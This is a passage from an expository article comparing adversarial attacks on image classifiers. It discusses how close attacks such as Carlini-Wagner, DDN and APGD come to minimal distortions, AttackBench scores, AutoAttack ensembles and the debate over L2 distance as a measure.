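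A linear fit between the attack distances and the exact ones explained over 99% of the variation, so a researcher could largely correct for the overestimate. Faster settings, which took about eight hours on a desktop computer, gave errors of 4.65% and 2.04%. The full experiment with the verifier took about 45,000 processor-core hours.

These results may somewhat overstate how close the attacks come to the true minimum, because Marro and Lombardi left out the 12% of MNIST cases and 16% of CIFAR-10 cases in which the verifier did not prove a minimum. The networks were also weak by current standards. The CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary training labelled only 48% to 56% of images correctly.

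For larger networks, faster verifiers provide only a lower bound on the minimum. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compares such bounds with PGD's upper bounds on ten images per dataset. The L∞ lower bounds were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the upper bounds for MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and 1.5 to 2 times smaller for CIFAR-10 networks. Much of this gap probably comes from loose lower bounds. When Tjeng and colleagues computed exact L∞ minima for small MNIST networks, the best lower bound from the faster methods was less than half the true value.

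None of these comparisons measures an attack's error under L2. That error could be measured on small networks, because the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues can minimise L2 distance without extra binary variables.

### Scores without the exact answer

On networks of realistic size, researchers replace the unknown minimum with the smallest distance that any attack has found for each image. The optimality score of Cinà and colleagues does this by comparing areas under the curves of robust accuracy against distortion:

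(ρ₀ε₀ − A) / (ρ₀ε₀ − A*)

Here ρ₀ is the accuracy without an attack, and ε₀ is the smallest distortion at which the combined results leave no image correctly labelled. A and A* are the areas up to ε₀ under the attack's curve and the combined curve, respectively. A stronger attack has a smaller area, and an attack that finds nothing within ε₀ scores 0%.

Suppose two attacks find these distances for three correctly labelled images:

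| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Area | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.633 | 84.6% |
| Attack B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.600 | 92.3% |
| Best of both | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.567 | 100% |

Under attack A, accuracy is 100% up to a distortion of 0.2, then two thirds up to 0.7 and one third up to 1.0. The area under this curve is 0.2 + 0.333 + 0.1 = 0.633. Since ρ₀ and ε₀ are both 1, the score is 0.367/0.433, or 84.6%.

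Attack B scores higher even though its average distance is longer (0.77 against 0.63). The areas stop at ε₀ = 1.0, so B's result of 1.5 on the third image doesn't lower its score, and a complete failure there wouldn't either. The same percentage error in distance can also produce different scores. An attack whose distances were all 10% too long would score 94.6% here, but 99.2% if the best distances were 0.05, 0.1 and 1.0. If every attack in the pool misses the same nearby adversarial example, all their scores are too high.

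### AttackBench

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks, and a selection of them on four ImageNet networks, with 2,000 passes per image. They report 815 experiments, but the numbers they list for the two datasets add up to 650. The table gives the five best attacks under L2, averaged over the networks.

| CIFAR-10 | Score | ImageNet | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
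| DDN | 92.9% | DDN | 98.6% |
| APGD | 92.9% | Targeted APGD | 98.1% |
| Targeted APGD | 92.2% | Iterative gradient method | 97.3% |
| PDGD | 91.7% | FMN | 97.1% |
| FMN | 90.8% | APGD | 95.9% |

The Carlini-Wagner attack is in neither list. The published paper gives it a score of 62.5% in a table of the worst attacks, but that score is for the L∞ version of the attack. In the appendix of the paper's extended version, Cinà and colleagues list the L2 scores for each CIFAR-10 network, separately for each software library. The last row averages these scores.

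| Network | DDN | AdvLib | Foolbox | CleverHans | ART | TorchAttacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.0 | 96.0 | 95.8 | 95.5 | 84.8 | 65.3 |
| Certified training | 88.7 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 44.0 | 46.6 | 60.3 |
| Confidence-calibrated training | 97.9 | 81.3 | 77.0 | 95.2 | 88.6 | 44.8 |
| Strongest activations only | 83.2 | 79.0 | 67.3 | 61.2 | 58.0 | 69.3 |
| Adversarial training, extra data | 96.6 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 95.5 | 68.8 | 84.4 |
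| Average | 92.9 | 81.8 | 78.6 | 78.3 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

The DDN column is for Foolbox's version, and the other columns are for versions of Carlini-Wagner. No library's Carlini-Wagner is the best for every network. Even choosing the best version for each network gives an average of only 85.2, almost eight points below DDN.

Some of the lower scores are doubtful. On the undefended network, the TorchAttacks version of APGD made a single forward pass per image, and its success rate of 5.2% is the network's ordinary error rate. It therefore found no adversarial examples and should have scored 0, but its score in the appendix is 66.2. ART's Carlini-Wagner attack scored 58.0 on the network that keeps only the strongest activations, although it failed on about 96% of the images this network labels correctly. Foolbox's version succeeded on at least 99% of images for every network, so its average of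 78.6 is probably the most reliable figure for Carlini-Wagner.

The leading attacks' scores also depend on the library. On ImageNet under L2, APGD scored 95.9% in AdvLib and 36.2% in its original code, which by default uses cross-entropy instead of the difference-of-logits ratio. AdvLib also has two versions of DDN, one of which skips the rounding to 256 brightness levels. On the network with confidence-calibrated training, where the best known distances are all below about 0.13, DDN scored 98.0 without rounding and 82.4 with it, so the top scores can include changes too fine for an ordinary image file to store.

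### The effect of the budget

The budget of 2,000 passes puts Carlini-Wagner at a disadvantage because it allows about 1,000 steps, while Carlini's program may take 90,000. Cinà and colleagues had to shorten the attack to fit the whole search over the penalty constant c into this budget. As in the FMN comparison, the scores therefore measure how the attack does on a small budget, not what its full version can find.

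Carlini-Wagner, run for its full number of steps, came within several per cent of newer attacks on most networks in the comparisons by Rony and colleagues and by Matyasko and Chau. AttackBench's results are consistent with this on two networks, the undefended one and the one trained with extra data, where the best versions of Carlini-Wagner are within about two points of DDN even with fewer steps.

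On the certified network, the best version is 28 points behind, and a larger budget might not close that gap. Even the full attack failed almost completely on an MNIST network trained with the same method, CROWN-IBP.

Part of the difference may come from how the attacks take steps. Nearly all the top attacks normalise or project the gradient, so its size does not determine the step length. None of them keeps a fixed step size, and only a few use Adam or momentum. Carlini-Wagner uses Adam with a fixed learning rate, however long it runs.

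No attack was best on every network. DDN and APGD tied for the highest average on CIFAR-10, but on the network that keeps only the strongest activations, AdvLib's APGD scored 95.8 and DDN scored 83.2. ALMA had the top score on the network trained with extra data (98.4) but scored only 37.6 on the strongest-activations network.

### Ensembles and AutoAttack

Researchers usually guard against such failures by combining attacks. AutoAttack, a package Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, runs two versions of APGD, then FAB, then Square, a random search that needs no gradients. RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, uses AutoAttack to measure robust accuracy at a single distortion limit.

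Scionis and colleagues compared AutoAttack with their own ensembles of minimum-norm attacks on 30 defended networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet. They used 17 of the networks to decide how many passes each attack should get and held back the other 13 for testing. They attacked each network on 1,000 images, with total budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image.

The L2 limits were 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3.0 for ImageNet. The ensemble with 12,000 passes reduced robust accuracy more than AutoAttack did on 21 defences and by the same amount on eight. AutoAttack did better on one CIFAR-10 network, where accuracy was 70.3% under AutoAttack and 70.4% under the ensemble, a difference of one image. The ensemble's advantage was at most 1.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 but reached 4.8 on ImageNet, where one network's accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble.

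AutoAttack averaged at most 7,566 passes in these L2 tests, so the comparison with 12,000 passes is uneven. But the smallest ensemble, which used 4,000 passes, left a lower accuracy than AutoAttack on seven of the eight held-back CIFAR-10 defences. AutoAttack used between 5,872 and 7,006 passes on those seven. AutoAttack remains a strong baseline under L∞, where the largest ensemble matched or beat it on only 13 of the 30 defences.

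Neither package contains the Carlini-Wagner attack, so these results don't show whether adding it would have found closer examples. The new ensembles also contain only gradient-based attacks, and Scionis and colleagues warn that these ensembles cannot faithfully evaluate defences that mask gradients. Square is better suited to testing such defences.

The ranking of defences also depends on the chosen distortion limit. When Scionis and colleagues varied AutoAttack's L2 limit on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences moved by at least five places. At a limit of 0.5, for example, a network trained against L∞ changes with extra data had a robust accuracy of 70.3%, compared with 58.9% for one trained against three norms at once. The second network had the higher robust accuracy at larger limits.

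Scionis and colleagues therefore rank defences by the area under the whole curve. They divide it by the area for an imaginary defence whose distance on each image is the largest that any real defence achieved. The two networks then score almost the same, 59.5% and 60.4%. This avoids choosing a single limit but gives the same weight to every distortion in the range, including some that may not matter for a particular use.

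The curves can also save computation. More passes can only lower a defence's curve, so Scionis and colleagues recommend rejecting a new defence if it already does worse after 4,000 passes than an established one does after 12,000. This settles the comparison under their ensemble, but a better attack might lower the established defence's curve too.

### The dispute over L2

Even an exact L2 minimum can be a poor measure of what a person would notice. Suppose an MNIST image shows a "1" as a white vertical line 20 pixels tall and one pixel wide. Moving the line sideways by one pixel switches 40 pixels between black and white, an L2 distortion of √40, or about 6.3, but the image still clearly shows a 1. Adding a horizontal bar of eight white pixels at the top could turn it into a 7, with a distortion of √8, or about 2.8, less than half as large.

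L2 distortion is also a poor model of the limits most real attackers face. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter needs it to stay recognisable, but it doesn't have to be almost identical to the original. They can crop it, add a border or choose a different picture. A network with a large minimal L2 distortion may still fail against all three.

Researchers who use these norms generally accept the first objection. Carlini and colleagues call the choice of distance "a difficult question" and use standard norms for consistency with earlier work. Marro and Lombardi describe such distances as a simplification of human perception that is adequate when the limit is small enough. This is a reasonable defence of the usual CIFAR-10 limit, because an L2 distortion of 0.5, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by about 2.3 of the 255 brightness steps. A network that gives the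 image a different label after such a small change has made a mistake, whether or not a real attacker would use that change.

The same reply supports using minimal distortion to find weaknesses, but not treating a large distance as proof of security. It is also less convincing for scores based on whole curves. One CIFAR-10 curve in AttackBench extends to an L2 distortion of about 10, which is an average change of about 46 brightness steps per value. A change that large could alter what the image shows, so the original label may no longer be correct.

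Another response is to test more kinds of change. The verifier of Tjeng and colleagues can handle some other changes, such as blurring, if the set of changed images is a union of polytopes. Scionis and colleagues use four norms and suggest adding attacks that alter a patch of the image or its meaning. One norm is not enough, because in their results the CIFAR-10 defence that ranked first under L∞, the norm used in its training, came 16th of 20 under L2.
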